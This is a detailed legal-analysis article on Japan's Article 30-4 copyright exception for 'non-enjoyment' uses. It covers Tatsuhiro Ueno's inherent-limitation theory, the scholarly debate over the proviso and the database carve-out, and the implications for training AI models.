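# Tatsuhiro Ueno's theory of "non-enjoyment" uses in Japanese copyright law

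## What does Article 30-4 permit, and how did Ueno come to the question?

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 1 January 2019, lets anyone use a copyrighted work without the owner's permission when the purpose is not for a person to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it. Enjoyment (*kyōju*) means the intellectual or emotional satisfaction a person gets from reading, viewing or listening to a work. A use not meant to give the user or anyone else this satisfaction is a non-enjoyment use (*hikyōju*). Examples include taking a computer program apart to study it, copying a painting to test a camera, and extracting data from a large body of text. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, argues in *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes* (2021) that non-enjoyment uses fall outside the inherent scope of copyright.

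### Copies that nobody reads

Copyright protects original expression, the concrete form an author gives to a work, such as its sentences or melody. Ideas, facts and style are free for everyone to use. Under Japanese law, copying protected expression counts as reproduction whether or not anyone ever looks at the copy. Article 2(1)(xv) of the Act defines reproduction as physical replication, and Article 21 gives authors the exclusive right to it. Loading a work into a computer counts as reproduction, as Ueno notes in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2026), and it can infringe even if the copy never leaves the company that made it.

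Anyone who makes such a copy without permission needs a limitation, a provision that takes a particular kind of use out of the owner's control. The *Copyright Act* (1970), in Japanese Law Translation's English version, sets out the rights in Articles 21 to 28 and the limitations in Articles 30 to 50. Each limitation covers a specific use, such as private copying, copying in libraries or quotation, under its own conditions, and the list is closed. Japan has never had a general fair use clause like that of the United States, under which a court weighs the purpose of a use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

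Yoshiyuki Tamura (2003), in an article on limiting copyright as technology changes, used the fax to show how awkward this could be. A fax leaves the original with the sender and produces a copy at the other end, so every transmission is a reproduction. The private copying rule in Article 30(1) does not help a business, because lawyers generally read it as excluding copies made within companies. If the head of a legal department travels from Tokyo to Hokkaido and asks the office to fax one page of a book the department has bought, the office needs the copyright owner's permission on the usual reading.

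### Ueno's case for a general clause

Ueno has been a professor at Waseda since 2013, according to the research database KAKEN, and taught at Rikkyo University before that. He directs Waseda's Research Center for the Legal System of Intellectual Property. He also sat on the subcommittee that produced the General Understanding on AI and Copyright, the non-binding guidance of March 2024, so he writes about Article 30-4 partly as someone who helped shape its official interpretation.

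Ueno came to the subject through copyright limitations in general, not through computers. He had planned to lecture on quotation in September 2007, when he was still an associate professor at Rikkyo, but Tamura had covered it at the same seminar six months earlier. Ueno instead chose a problem he thought was common to all the limitations. His lecture, *Reconsidering the Limitations on Rights in Copyright Law* (2007), argued against the habit of reading them as narrowly as possible.

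Courts and leading scholars justified that habit by arguing that copyright law exists primarily to protect authors, so limitations are exceptions and should be read strictly. But Article 1 of the Act doesn't state that priority clearly enough to support the argument. In Japanese Law Translation's bilingual text, the Act's purpose is to protect authors' rights "while according attention to the fair exploitation" of their works. Authors' groups complained about those words before the Act passed in 1970. Kenji Adachi, a senior official, answered that the drafters had put a comma after them to show that fair exploitation came second, though Ueno questioned how much difference a comma could make.

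Ueno's own reply was that authors' rights and users' rights both derive from basic rights in the constitution, and no express rule ranks one above the other, so copyright law has to balance the two. If so, neither side starts with priority, and a limitation is as much a part of the law's purpose as the right it limits. The case for reading all limitations narrowly would then lose its premise, though this would not show that any given limitation should be read broadly.

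The practical half of the lecture lists odd results. Libraries may copy "a part" of a work for a reader's research, which the Act's drafter took to mean half at most. Each haiku is a complete work, so on that reading a library could copy at most half of one. Ueno had run into the rule himself when the National Diet Library declined to copy a few pages by a judge because they had appeared in a volume of essays, and told him to get the author's signature. If he had borrowed the volume, he could have copied all of it at a convenience store under the private copying rule.

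Judges found ways to avoid results they disliked, but these worried Ueno too. In one case, a photograph in a lighting catalogue showed a piece of calligraphy. The court found no infringement because viewers could hardly perceive the calligraphy's aesthetic qualities at that reduced size. Ueno saw the appeal of the outcome but thought the reasoning was too broad. By the same logic, anyone could cut the calligraphy out of the catalogue and sell it on a key ring, whatever the seller's intentions or the loss to the owner. Other decisions, mostly on the author's right to object to alterations, relied on implied consent, abuse of rights or custom. Nobody could predict which ground a court would choose or which facts would matter under it.

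So he proposed a general clause, modelled on Article 20(2) rather than on American fair use. Article 20(2), on alterations to a work, lists three permitted kinds and then adds any others that are unavoidable given the nature of the work and the purpose and manner of its use. Ueno's clause would similarly come after the specific limitations, perhaps as a new Article 49-2, and would permit a use that none of them covered if the use was justified in light of stated factors. A closing condition could exclude uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner. For the factors, he started from the criteria in Article 20(2) and suggested adding considerations from American fair use and from the three-step test, the treaty rule that confines limitations to special cases which neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably prejudice the author. He left the final list for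 later work. He put the clause last partly for tactical reasons, because at the head of the list it might look as if copyright were limited as a general principle.

The obvious objection is that such a clause makes the law uncertain. Ueno answered that the law was already uncertain, since judges were creating unwritten limitations case by case, and that everyone would at least know what to argue about if a clause named the relevant factors. His answer has merit, but it is weaker for a company that wants to know today whether it may build a product. Such companies weighed heavily in what the government did next.

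### From fair use to "flexible" provisions

The reasons for supporting a general clause soon changed. *General Provisions on Copyright Limitations*, an article from Kobe University, distinguishes early supporters, who wanted a proper legal basis for results the courts were reaching anyway, from later ones, who hoped to encourage innovation by narrowing the scope of infringement. Ueno's lecture is closer to the early position, although he also wanted room for parody, search engines and web archives.

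The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is in charge of copyright, recounts the legislative history in its *Basic Approach to Provisions for Flexible Limitations on Rights* (2019). Parliament began by adding more specific limitations in 2009, with separate provisions for search engines, copies made in the course of running a computer, and data analysis (former Article 47-7). In the same year, the government's intellectual property plan called for a "Japanese-style fair use" clause. An advisory report of January 2011 recommended a narrower clause covering three categories of use that did owners no particular harm. One category was use that does not involve enjoying a work's expression, the concept now at the centre of Article 30-4. In 2012 Parliament enacted still narrower provisions, including one on testing recording technology that was also numbered 30-4.

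Industry kept up its pressure, now with a focus on big data and AI, and the advisory council issued another report in April 2017. The council sorted uses by how much they might harm copyright owners. It recommended the most open wording for its "first layer", uses that are not a work's intended use and do not normally harm the owner. The cabinet submitted a bill on 23 February 2018, and Parliament passed it on 18 May. Two of the new provisions, Articles 30-4 and 47-4, implement the first layer. Article 47-4 covers copies incidental to using a work on a computer, such as caches and backups. Article 47-5 covers uses that may harm owners slightly, and lets search and analysis services show small portions of works along with their results.

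The council had considered an American-style fair use clause and rejected it. It found that most Japanese companies are anxious to obey the law, dislike litigation and value clarity over flexibility. The public's understanding of copyright was still patchy, so a vague rule might encourage careless infringement. And because Japan has no statutory damages, owners who sued would often spend more than they recovered. The council expected that an open clause would do little to promote fair uses and would be more likely to encourage unfair ones. It also thought the legislature should define the limits of a right enforced by criminal penalties.

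It is hard to say how much of this goes back to Ueno. In a 2021 lecture, *Copyright as a "Human Right"?*, he suggested that his talks in the same seminar series had helped bring about developments such as the flexible provisions. The agency's history cites business demand and successive government plans. The closing condition of Article 30-4 closely resembles the one he sketched in 2007, but similar wording was already in other parts of the Act, such as Article 35 on schools. His clause would have had a judge weigh several factors for any kind of use, whereas the main rule of Article 30-4 depends on a single question about purpose. The article does little for parody and public web archives, two of the uses he had hoped to help, because people read or watch the result.

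### The provision, clause by clause

The main rule permits any use that does not aim at enjoyment of what the work expresses, whether by the user or by someone else. The agency reads this as a question about what the act is directed at: does it aim to satisfy someone's intellectual or emotional wants through viewing, reading or listening? The user's own account of the purpose does not settle the matter, since outward circumstances count as well. The agency imagines someone who invites a large audience to a film and calls the event a test of techniques for moving people. That is a film screening, and the label changes nothing. (The agency's guidance does not bind the courts.)

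Article 30-4 does not apply even when enjoyment is only a secondary purpose. For example, it does not cover an electronics shop that plays a Blu-ray film all day so that customers can compare televisions, because the shop knows they will also watch the film. The agency reaches the same conclusion about a drawing class that copies famous manga for its students to imitate, even if the main aim is to teach technique.

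Article 30-4 permits use only "to the extent considered necessary". The agency gives the example of manufacturers who copy works of art to develop a camera, a printer or a traditional paper suited to reproductions. They copy the works to check whether the image is distorted, or how ink and gold leaf look on the sheet, not to admire the picture. Copying more than such a test reasonably requires could itself be a sign that they were seeking enjoyment.

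The words "in any way" allow the use to take any form, including copying a work, transmitting it, or giving copies to someone else. A comparison of the old and new texts by SOFTIC, a Japanese software foundation, also shows that Article 30-4 applies to works in general, whereas the 2012 testing provision applied only to published works.

Three listed cases follow the main rule:

- testing done to develop technology for recording or otherwise using works, or to put it into practice;
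- data analysis, defined as extracting elements such as language, sounds or images from a large number of works or other large volume of data, and comparing, classifying or otherwise analysing them;
- use in computer processing, or otherwise, without any human perception of the work's expression, as when communications equipment stores works in the background.

In the agency's view, a single song can contain enough data to meet the definition of analysis. The last case excludes running a computer program, because programs run without anyone perceiving the code and their ordinary use would otherwise need no permission.

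These cases are illustrations meant to make the rule more predictable, and a use that fits none of them is still lawful if it meets the main rule. Article 47-4 extends to other cases "similarly" directed at its purposes, whereas Article 30-4 was deliberately drafted to cover "any other case" in which enjoyment is not a purpose. For example, a scholar who copies books to trace how writers have spelled a Japanese word is not developing technology, so the 2012 testing provision would not have covered the copying. The agency considers it lawful under Article 30-4 because the books serve only as research material.

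Article 30-4 lets a company copy whole books to find which ones contain a word, and then list their titles and authors. It does not cover displaying the passage where the word occurs, because readers can enjoy that passage. To display it, the company must rely on Article 47-5 and keep the extract minor.

The wording is harder to apply to reverse engineering, the study of a program by taking it apart, because few people read machine code to enjoy the thoughts and sentiments in it. The agency therefore treats enjoying a program as enjoying its functions, which a user normally does by running it. Analysts may convert the code into readable form, remove the part of a virus that hinders analysis, or preserve the contents of an infected computer for others to examine. They may also run the program if they do so to study it and not to benefit from its functions. The agency suggests that they use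 a dedicated computer and keep written reports in case they have to prove their purpose. It also warns that a licence forbidding reverse engineering raises a separate question of contract.

The article's proviso withdraws the permission where a use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, considering the nature and purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. The agency attributes the proviso to Japan's treaty obligations, because a rule open to uses that nobody could foresee in 2018 needed a safeguard against harmful ones. The test is whether the use conflicts with the market for the work or obstructs a potential future market. One example the agency gave of a use that fails this test is copying a database for analysis when its owner sells it for that purpose.

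## Why would a use without enjoyment fall outside copyright?

Lawmakers can have different reasons for letting people analyse works freely, and the reason affects how far the freedom extends. Ueno (2024) distinguishes three such reasons in *Generative AI and the Data Analysis Provision*, a set of lecture slides that quotes his book of the same year.

One argument for permitting analysis is that it benefits the public by helping research and innovation. Ueno's example is recital 8 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, which justifies text and data mining by its value to researchers and, through them, to innovation. When the Japanese government consulted on its reform in March 2017, the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association similarly asked it to confine copyright limitations to uses with a strong public need that did not unreasonably harm copyright owners.

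Another possible reason is a competing right. Christophe Geiger and Bernd Justin Jütte have argued for a fundamental "right to research", which legislatures and courts would have to balance against copyright. Ueno's 2007 lecture, which set authors' constitutional rights against those of users, was closer to this reasoning.

Under what Ueno calls the inherent-limitation approach, analysis needs no permission because copyright has no good reason to cover it. This justification doesn't depend on a benefit or a competing right. Ueno puts Article 30-4 under this approach.

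A legislature that cares about public benefit may well favour researchers over businesses, as the EU did. There, owners can opt out of commercial text and data mining, but not of mining by research organisations for scientific purposes. If copyright never properly covered the activity, however, it doesn't matter who carries it out or why. Under Article 30-4, companies can analyse works for profit and owners cannot opt out.

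### The argument from payment

The inherent-limitation argument has four steps:

1. Copyright secures the owner's chance to collect payment from people who want to enjoy the work.
2. Analysing a work does not normally lead to anyone enjoying it.
3. Analysis therefore does not normally cost the owner any payment of that kind.
4. So analysis lies outside the proper scope of copyright, even though it formally involves copying.

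The premise about payment comes from the government. In its 2017 report, the advisory council traced a work's economic value to what people pay to enjoy it. Takeshi Maeda, a copyright scholar at Kobe University, collected similar statements from the parliamentary debate in *On the Flexible Limitation Provisions* (2019). In one, an official named Nakaoka told a lower-house committee that copyright law aims to secure payment in the ordinary market, where people pay to enjoy works. The Agency for Cultural Affairs concluded that a use not aimed at enjoyment leaves this market intact, and so does not normally harm the interests the Act protects.

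This is why the council put non-enjoyment uses in its first layer. Its second layer, the basis of Article 47-5, contains uses that may harm the owner slightly. The third contains uses that may compete with the work in its own market but that the legislature may still want to encourage for public policy reasons. Maeda thinks that slight and serious harm differ only in degree, since in both cases lawmakers have to weigh the owner's loss against someone else's gain. He sees no loss to weigh in non-enjoyment uses. Even the Japan Book Publishers Association, which doubted in 2017 that businesses much needed flexible provisions, accepted that some uses do not greatly affect owners.

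The first layer is slightly wider than non-enjoyment because it includes some uses that lead to enjoyment, such as a browser cache that helps someone read a web page. The agency regards the cache as harmless because the owner already had a chance to charge for access to the page. The ultimate criterion is whether the owner loses a payment, and the absence of enjoyment is one reason to think the owner does not.

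Ueno presents most of this as the legislature's reasoning. He writes that the purpose of Article 30-4 is "close to" the inherent-limitation approach, citing the council's classification and the official explanations. In the abstract of *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes*, he describes the idea as the theory underlying the provision, concedes that it might sound unusual, and suggests that other countries might learn from it. He also relies on it himself when he interprets the proviso. He argues that cases of unreasonable harm must be exceptional, since the legislature classed non-enjoyment uses as normally harmless, and that they must involve an interest that copyright protects.

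Ueno supports the theory with an analogy from trademark law. Japan's Trademark Act defines the "use" of a mark broadly, but a use infringes only if it indicates where goods come from or distinguishes them from other goods. Suppose a company sells ink ribbons and prints on the box the name of the fax machine they fit. Buyers take the name as information about compatibility, not about who made the ribbons, so the company has not used it "as a trademark". Parliament wrote this doctrine into the Act in 2014. Ueno considers copying for analysis similar because it is reproduction in form but does not affect what copyright protects.

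The analogy shows that a right can be defined more broadly than its purpose, and that the purpose already takes priority under Japanese trademark law. It doesn't show that copyright's purpose is to secure payment for enjoyment. Trademark lawyers broadly agree that marks exist to indicate origin, but the reproduction right in Article 21 of the Copyright Act does not mention readers or listeners.

### Similar theories in Europe

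Rossana Ducato and Alain Strowel reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 article, which Ueno quotes at length. They argued that a copy infringes only if it involves using the work "as a work". In text and data mining, the work serves as a tool or as data, and there is no public to enjoy it. They pointed to the American litigation over Google Books, where the court stressed that Google had copied the books to provide information about them. The court relied on fair use, which the EU lacks. Ducato and Strowel wanted to reach the same result by making use "as a work" a requirement for infringement. They thought this requirement would still be necessary under the 2019 directive, for instance to permit copies that help detect plagiarism.

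In Japan, however, Article 30-4 is legally one of the Act's limitations. As Borghi (2020) points out in *Copyright exceptions as users rights*, an exception presupposes that the act would otherwise fall within the rule, so it is awkward to call Article 30-4 an exception for uses that copyright never properly covered. Ueno answers that the provision is a limitation only in form. But the form matters, because a company that relies on Article 30-4 may copy only as much as it needs and is subject to the proviso. Neither restriction would apply if its copying were not an infringement to begin with.

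The two approaches also differ on works with a practical function. Ducato and Strowel would exempt copies made to use or repair such works, but Article 30-4 does not cover a copy made to run a program in the ordinary way.

Ueno also cites Séverine Dusollier ("redefined scope of exploitation"), Bernt Hugenholtz ("exploitative uses"), and Ole-Andreas Rognstad and Joost Poort ("reasonable exploitation"). They all use the term exploitation, which can occur without enjoyment. A company that copies a million novels to build a product for sale is exploiting them in the ordinary sense, even if nobody reads them. Anyone who uses exploitation as the test would need a further reason to permit that copying. The main rule of Article 30-4 permits it simply because the company does not aim at enjoyment.

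*Text and data mining exceptions in the development of generative AI models* (2024) compares the Japanese rule with the German idea of *freier Werkgenuss*, the free enjoyment of a work. It recommends that EU countries consider a flexible exception on this basis, and argues that such an exception could satisfy the three-step test. The resemblance is partly verbal. The German phrase refers to everyone's freedom to read a book or listen to a record, since authors control acts such as copying and distribution but not enjoyment itself. Article 30-4 instead permits copying that serves no one's enjoyment. Still, both ideas fit the view that copyright is an indirect way of charging an audience.

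A version of the argument in international law could also help countries that worry about breaching the three-step test. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, gives authors control over reproduction "in any manner or form" but never defines reproduction. At a conference in 1996, negotiators considered a draft that would have confirmed that reproduction includes temporary copies, such as those a computer makes while displaying a web page. Denmark, Norway and several other countries objected that such copies were not reproductions in the convention's sense, and the conference dropped the draft. If "reproduction" can be read to exclude temporary copies, perhaps it can also be read to exclude copies made only for automated analysis, in which case the three-step test would not apply to them.

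This argument is strained, because collections of works for analysis are often permanent and the same conference adopted a statement that storing a work in digital form is a reproduction. The vote was 51 to 5 with 30 abstentions, so the statement's authority is open to dispute. Japan did not rely on this argument either, and it added the proviso with its treaty obligations in mind.

### Why should only enjoyment count?

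The weakest part of the argument is its premise about payment. People usually pay for books, films and songs because they want to enjoy them, but that doesn't show that the law should let owners charge only for enjoyment.

Maeda addressed this gap in a January 2024 article, part of which Ueno reproduces in his slides. Maeda argued that people make works for others to appreciate, and that copyright exists to encourage them to do so. If creators can charge that audience, they have as much incentive as the law needs to give them. He therefore rejected the complaint that Japan had sacrificed copyright owners to the generative AI business. Owners do lose out if copying for training ends with people enjoying the copied works, but Article 30-4 does not permit such uses.

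Maeda thought that the Japanese test might protect copyright owners better than foreign rules based on commercial or research purposes. This is plausible, because a charity that posts novels online for free harms novelists more than a company that counts the adverbs in them.

Whether payments from the audience provide enough incentive is an empirical question, though. The answer could change if companies use novels to build products that compete for the same readers, even when the products reproduce none of the novelists' expression. The Act also doesn't limit protection to the minimum that creators need in other respects. For example, copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death.

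Maeda had noticed another difficulty in 2019. If a non-enjoyment use does not deprive owners of anything that copyright protects, it is unclear when the proviso could ever apply. One of the two answers he saw was the government's apparent view that copyright sometimes does protect income from non-enjoyment uses, at least for special kinds of work such as databases sold for analysis. The proviso could then apply in those cases, but this view abandons the claim that copyright protects only payment for enjoyment.

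Maeda preferred to count a use as enjoyment whenever owners should be able to charge for it. Analysing such a database and running a program would then both be enjoyment. The proviso would mainly apply to copying that was very likely to lead to other uses and so reduce owners' sales.

This makes the theory consistent but may also make it circular. If enjoyment means whatever owners should be able to charge for, a lack of enjoyment cannot show that they should not be able to charge. For ordinary works, Maeda defines enjoyment independently, as perceiving the expression and taking in the thoughts or sentiments behind it. For functional works, he does not require perception, only that someone benefits from the function. The circularity is therefore a problem mostly for works that people value for their usefulness, which can include collections of text.

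### Income from training licences

Some copyright owners now sell licences and data feeds for text and data mining, and the General Understanding lists examples. Suppose a publisher charges AI developers for a feed of its articles, and one developer copies them from the publisher's public website instead. The publisher loses a fee even though nobody reads the copies. This seems to refute the claim that analysis costs the owner nothing.

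The reply is that the publisher is owed a fee only if it holds the right in dispute. If developers need no permission to analyse articles, the publisher has lost only income to which it was never entitled, and it can still charge for convenience, such as well-organised data. Masahiro Kurita (2025) reviews the Japanese debate on this point in *AI, Machine Learning and Individual Rights*. Sawada, in a 2022 commentary, suggested that the proviso might apply once a licensing market had developed so far that analysis was objectively one of a work's intended uses. Yasuyuki Echi objected that a commercial practice cannot turn a lawful act into an infringement. Kurita agrees, partly because copyright infringement can be a crime. Echi would still apply the proviso to training aimed at one creator's style.

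The reply shows that licence income cannot by itself establish a right to that income, but it doesn't show that the right should not exist. Film studios pay novelists for adaptations because the law requires permission, and few people would call that a reason to abolish adaptation rights. A defender of Article 30-4 can answer that an audience enjoys the film, whereas nobody enjoys a training set. But that answer depends only on the premise about enjoyment, so the point about licences adds nothing.

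That premise is least convincing for works made for machines from the start. A photographer might take thousands of pictures of road signs solely to sell them to companies that train image-recognition systems, so that training fees are the pictures' only income. Some Japanese scholars would apply the proviso to such cases. Kurita cites a proposal by Taichi Kakinuma to apply it only when someone makes a non-enjoyment use of a work created mainly for that kind of use. Matsushita (2025), in *On the Application of Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act to Machine Learning*, also limits the proviso to harm in a market for non-enjoyment uses, although he reads the rest of Article 30-4 very broadly. Both proposals would allow most training without permission. But under both, copyright can protect income unrelated to enjoyment, which the inherent-limitation argument in its pure form rules out.

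Kurita adds that the power to refuse a use, or to bargain over its price, helps to secure creators' economic autonomy, and that the constitution protects this power as property. A novelist who would never license her books for training loses no fee when a company copies them, but she does lose the ability to refuse, and the argument from payment does not account for that loss.

Kurita does not think it defeats Article 30-4, however. He questions whether control over the incidental copies made by a web crawler matters much to anyone's autonomy, and he expects most of the harm creators fear to come from AI output. He also cites the prohibitive cost of asking every owner and the risk that models would learn from a skewed sample if many refused. These are reasons of public benefit, and Kurita acknowledges that the legislature did not base the limitation directly on them. They would also support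 a narrower freedom, because they are weak when a developer needs only a few dozen images from an owner who is easy to find.

At the end of his 2024 slides, Ueno asks whether it is self-evident that non-enjoyment uses are not a work's intended use, and whether the answer could change with time and technology, which he calls a long-term question. This reservation is significant because the council put these uses in the first layer on the ground that they were not a work's intended use.

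Maeda argued in 2019 that courts could be trusted with such an open rule because ordinary people can tell from social convention what a work's intended use is. But conventions change, and if newspapers came to earn as much from AI developers as from readers, people might well start to see analysis as one of an article's purposes. Maeda's argument about incentives would also need to be reconsidered, since readers alone might no longer pay enough to fund the articles.

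## What did Article 30-4 keep from the older data analysis exception?

In 2009, Japan's parliament enacted former Article 47-7, which allowed companies to copy works for analysis. Ueno describes it as the world's first exception for data analysis. The United Kingdom followed in 2014, Germany in 2017 and France in 2018. Japan's 2018 amendment absorbed the exception into Article 30-4, a general rule about enjoyment. The amendment widened the permission in several ways, but it also replaced a narrow limit on that permission with an open-ended one. Scholars disagree about how much protection copyright owners gained from that change.

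### The 2009 exception

Former Article 47-7 let anyone record a work on a storage medium, or adapt it, to the extent necessary for analysis by computer. Saving a million web pages on a server, for example, counts as recording. The article mentioned adaptation because analysis can change a work's form. In his commentary on the Act, Moriyuki Kato regarded breaking a work into components and converting them for statistical processing as adaptation. According to another commentary, the same steps were copying, not adaptation, if a computer did them automatically from start to finish. Yasuyuki Echi, a law professor at Kyoto University, reports both views in *AI-Generated Materials, Machine Learning, and Copyright Law* (2020). The disagreement had little practical effect because the article permitted both acts.

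Companies could rely on the older exception as freely as universities, including for profit. The only works it did not cover were "database works" made for people who carry out data analysis. A database work is a database protected by copyright because its maker was creative in selecting or systematically arranging the information.

The older exception did not mention enjoyment. In its 2019 guidance, the Agency for Cultural Affairs justifies it with the same argument about payment that it uses for Article 30-4. The agency's history of the 2009 amendments gives a more general reason, which is that copyright formally covered some acts inside computers and networks that did owners no unreasonable harm. That is close to Ueno's inherent-limitation approach, but it doesn't explain why those acts did no unreasonable harm. Japan therefore had an unusually broad exception for data analysis before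 the theory of enjoyment was used to justify it.

### What changed in 2018

| | Former Article 47-7 | Article 30-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the Act | A separate exception | One example of non-enjoyment use |
| Means of analysis | By computer | Any means |
| Kind of analysis | Comparison, classification or "other statistical analysis" (*sono ta no tōkeiteki na kaiseki*) | Comparison, classification or "other analysis" (*sono ta no kaiseki*) |
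| Required purpose | "To carry out" analysis | "For use in" analysis |
| Permitted acts | Recording and adaptation | Use "in any way" |
| Extent | As far as necessary | As far as necessary |
| What it excludes | Database works made for analysts | Any use that would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests |

The current Japanese definition of data analysis no longer contains the word for "statistical", but the English translation that Ueno quotes in his 2026 article still ends the definition with "other statistical analysis". The agency explains that parliament removed the word because new kinds of analysis had appeared, and that Article 30-4 now covers recording works to train AI by deep learning. Echi describes the methods used in deep learning as algebraic and geometric. A developer in Japan doesn't have to show that its training counts as statistics, though the English translation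 suggests otherwise.

The theory of enjoyment influenced the removal of the computer requirement. The agency reasoned that if analysis is permitted because nobody enjoys the copyrighted work, it shouldn't matter whether a machine or a person does it. A researcher may now photocopy newspaper articles and classify them by hand.

The changes to purpose and permitted acts matter more to the AI industry. Under the old article, a company could make copies for its own analysis. Now it can also collect works for others to analyse, and sell or transmit the collection to them. The agency accepts this for training data as long as the recipients use it only to develop AI.

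Article 30-4 replaced the carve-out for databases with the general proviso. According to the agency, the old exception hadn't needed a general safeguard because it covered one specific situation, in which lawmakers expected no unreasonable harm, whereas Article 30-4 is open-ended.

### Did the proviso take anything back?

Before the amendment, a developer could copy any work for computer analysis except a database made for analysts. Now the owner of any work can argue that the copying unreasonably harms their interests. Read literally, the amended law may allow less copying for analysis than the old exception did, although the reform was meant to allow more.

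Ueno rejects that reading. He argues that the amendment was meant to expand the freedom to analyse works, so an act that was lawful before it should not have become unlawful. He cites a resolution of 17 May 2018 in which an upper house committee called on the government to publicise that acts assumed to fall within the existing limitations were meant to remain covered under the bill. He adds that unreasonable harm must be exceptional for first-layer uses. He concludes that, for recording and adapting works for computer analysis, the proviso basically applies only to databases made for analysts. He accepts that it may cover other cases for newly permitted acts, such as transmitting a dataset to another company or analysing works by hand.

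The government's statements support Ueno, though not conclusively. Nakaoka, the official who explained the bill to a lower-house committee, said that the thinking behind the old carve-out would basically not change. He gave the same example of harm, a database offered for analysis. But he also stated the general test, which is whether a use harms a work's present or potential market, and left the courts to apply it.

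Echi emphasises that general test. The old carve-out protected only the market for analysis databases, whereas the proviso refers to "the work", which can be any work copied for analysis. He gives the example of a company that copies every Disney film to develop an AI that makes films in the same style. The old article permitted this even if the new films would compete with the originals. He thinks a court applying Article 30-4 might well find that the copying obstructs a potential market for the Disney films.

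Echi also doubts that judges would adopt Ueno's two-part reading on the basis of a committee resolution. The reading would have strange results, since a company that copied photographs to train its own model would have to worry only about analysis databases, but if it sent the same photographs to a partner, the owner could rely on the whole proviso. Echi mentions the simpler alternative of limiting the proviso to the old carve-out for databases in all cases of data analysis, because parliament clearly meant to widen the freedom to analyze data. However, he thinks it would be a considerable strain to read a limit to databases into a text that doesn't mention them. He blames the drafting, which applies one proviso to every kind of non-enjoyment use, and suggests that courts might apply it differently to each kind.

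Echi is right about the wording, but Ueno's reading fits the purpose of the reform better. It would be odd for parliament to permit more kinds of analysis while letting copyright owners block much of the analysis that was already legal, especially after officials had promised continuity. The subcommittee that wrote the General Understanding left the question open.

Even if one accepts the argument from continuity, it covers only what the old article allowed, which is not entirely clear. If deep learning was not "statistical" analysis, then training by deep learning became lawful only with the amendment, and on Ueno's own reasoning the full proviso could apply to it. The argument would then lose most of its practical importance. Ueno evidently read the old article more broadly. In a 2017 column that Echi quotes, he wrote that it already permitted copying a director's films to develop an AI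 that generates new ones. This reading is harder to reconcile with the agency's explanation of the amendment, which gives deep learning as an example of what removing the word "statistical" made possible.

The committee's resolution is also ambiguous. It covers acts "assumed" to fall within the old limitations, which could mean every act that met their wording or only the kinds of act that lawmakers had in mind. Ueno's argument protects generative AI only under the first reading, because lawmakers in 2009 are unlikely to have considered it.

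Moving analysis under a rule about enjoyment created another possible restriction. The old article required only that the copying be for analysis. The General Understanding excludes copying from Article 30-4 if its purpose is enjoyment as well as analysis, for instance when a developer trains a model to output parts of the works. Ueno finds this position understandable, so he does not think Article 30-4's continuity with the old exception means that all copying for analysis must remain permitted.

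### Why protect databases made for analysis?

Copyright protects a database made for analysis, even though nobody enjoys a work when a computer analyses it, because analysts are the database's customers. A company that sells a labelled collection of texts for training AI has no readers to charge, unlike a novelist. If its customers could copy the collection freely, the company would lose the sales for which it made the collection.

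The carve-out for databases made for analysts caused no theoretical difficulty in 2009, when the exception didn't mention enjoyment and the carve-out just protected a market. It also fits the definition of the first layer, because analysis is the intended use of such a database. It began to raise Maeda's problem, how copyright can protect income from a use that nobody enjoys, only under Article 30-4. Ueno's continuity argument limits the problem to one kind of work, but the reason for that limit is historical. The photographer who sells road-sign pictures only to AI developers depends on analysts as much as the database makers do, but on Ueno's reading she cannot stop a developer from copying individual pictures for its own training. She might have a claim if the developer copied a creatively selected database of them.

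### A newspaper with a paid data feed

In the earlier case, a developer copies articles from a public website instead of paying for the publisher's data feed. If the publisher is a newspaper and the feed draws on a database of its articles, the General Understanding accepts that this copying may fall under the proviso when the copied articles, taken together, contain original expression from the database.

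According to Ueno, the newspaper would have to show that its archive is a database work, with creativity in the selection or systematic arrangement of its contents, and that it is organised so that people can readily analyse large amounts of information. Licensing an ordinary article archive for data mining is not enough, in his view. The newspaper would also have to show that the developer's collection is similar to the database and depends on it.

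Ueno finds the creativity in the newspaper's choice of which events to cover. A crawler that copies ten years of the paper probably reproduces that choice. A developer that gathers articles about rice prices from forty newspapers has largely made its own selection, so each paper would have a weaker claim. Dependence could also be an obstacle to a claim if the crawler visited only the public website and not the database.

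A newspaper that doesn't yet sell such a database may also have a claim. According to the General Understanding, a developer that gets round a publisher's block on AI crawlers and copies its site in bulk may be obstructing the future market for a database. This applies when the publisher's past dealings, such as licensing similar databases, suggest that it plans to sell one. An owner's objection isn't enough to remove the permission in Article 30-4, so the block alone doesn't make the proviso apply. Some subcommittee members doubted that even evading a block should trigger it. If the crawling is likely enough to end in a copy of the database, Ueno thinks the newspaper could ask a court to stop the crawling before it is complete.

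Even when the newspaper wins, the developer has infringed only the copyright in the database, not in each article. The draft for the subcommittee's final meeting, on 29 February 2024, did not say which work the proviso protected in the case of the blocked crawler. After repeated comments from Ueno, the subcommittee added the words "in relation to the relevant database work". A footnote explains that copying which obstructs the future market for a database does not obstruct the market for the individual works in it. A freelance columnist who has kept the copyright in her columns cannot rely on the newspaper's database to stop a developer from training on them.

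In July 2024 the agency published a *Checklist & Guidance on AI and Copyright* that seemed to offer owners more protection. It said they could legally prevent unauthorised training on works they put online by ensuring that a collection including those works was on sale as a training database. Ueno objects that this could mislead owners, because under the General Understanding they still could not rely on the copyright in the works themselves.

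His criticism is fair. An illustrator might follow the advice and sell a dataset of all 3,000 of her drawings. If a developer then copied 200 of them from her website, selling the dataset would not give her a claim for the individual drawings. She could rely on the copyright in the dataset only if its selection or arrangement was creative and the developer had copied that creative part. A dataset of everything she has drawn may involve no creative selection.

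### "Machine-learning paradise"

Ueno began calling Japan a "machine-learning paradise" in 2017, before Article 30-4 existed in its present form, so the phrase originally described former Article 47-7. He meant that developers in Japan could train AI on other people's works with fewer restrictions than elsewhere. He has since stressed that the phrase applies only to training. A model's output can infringe copyright in Japan, as it can in other countries.

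Ueno's slides compare the exceptions in five jurisdictions as they stood in February 2024:

| | UK | EU | Switzerland | Singapore | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows commercial analysis | No | Yes, unless the owner opts out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
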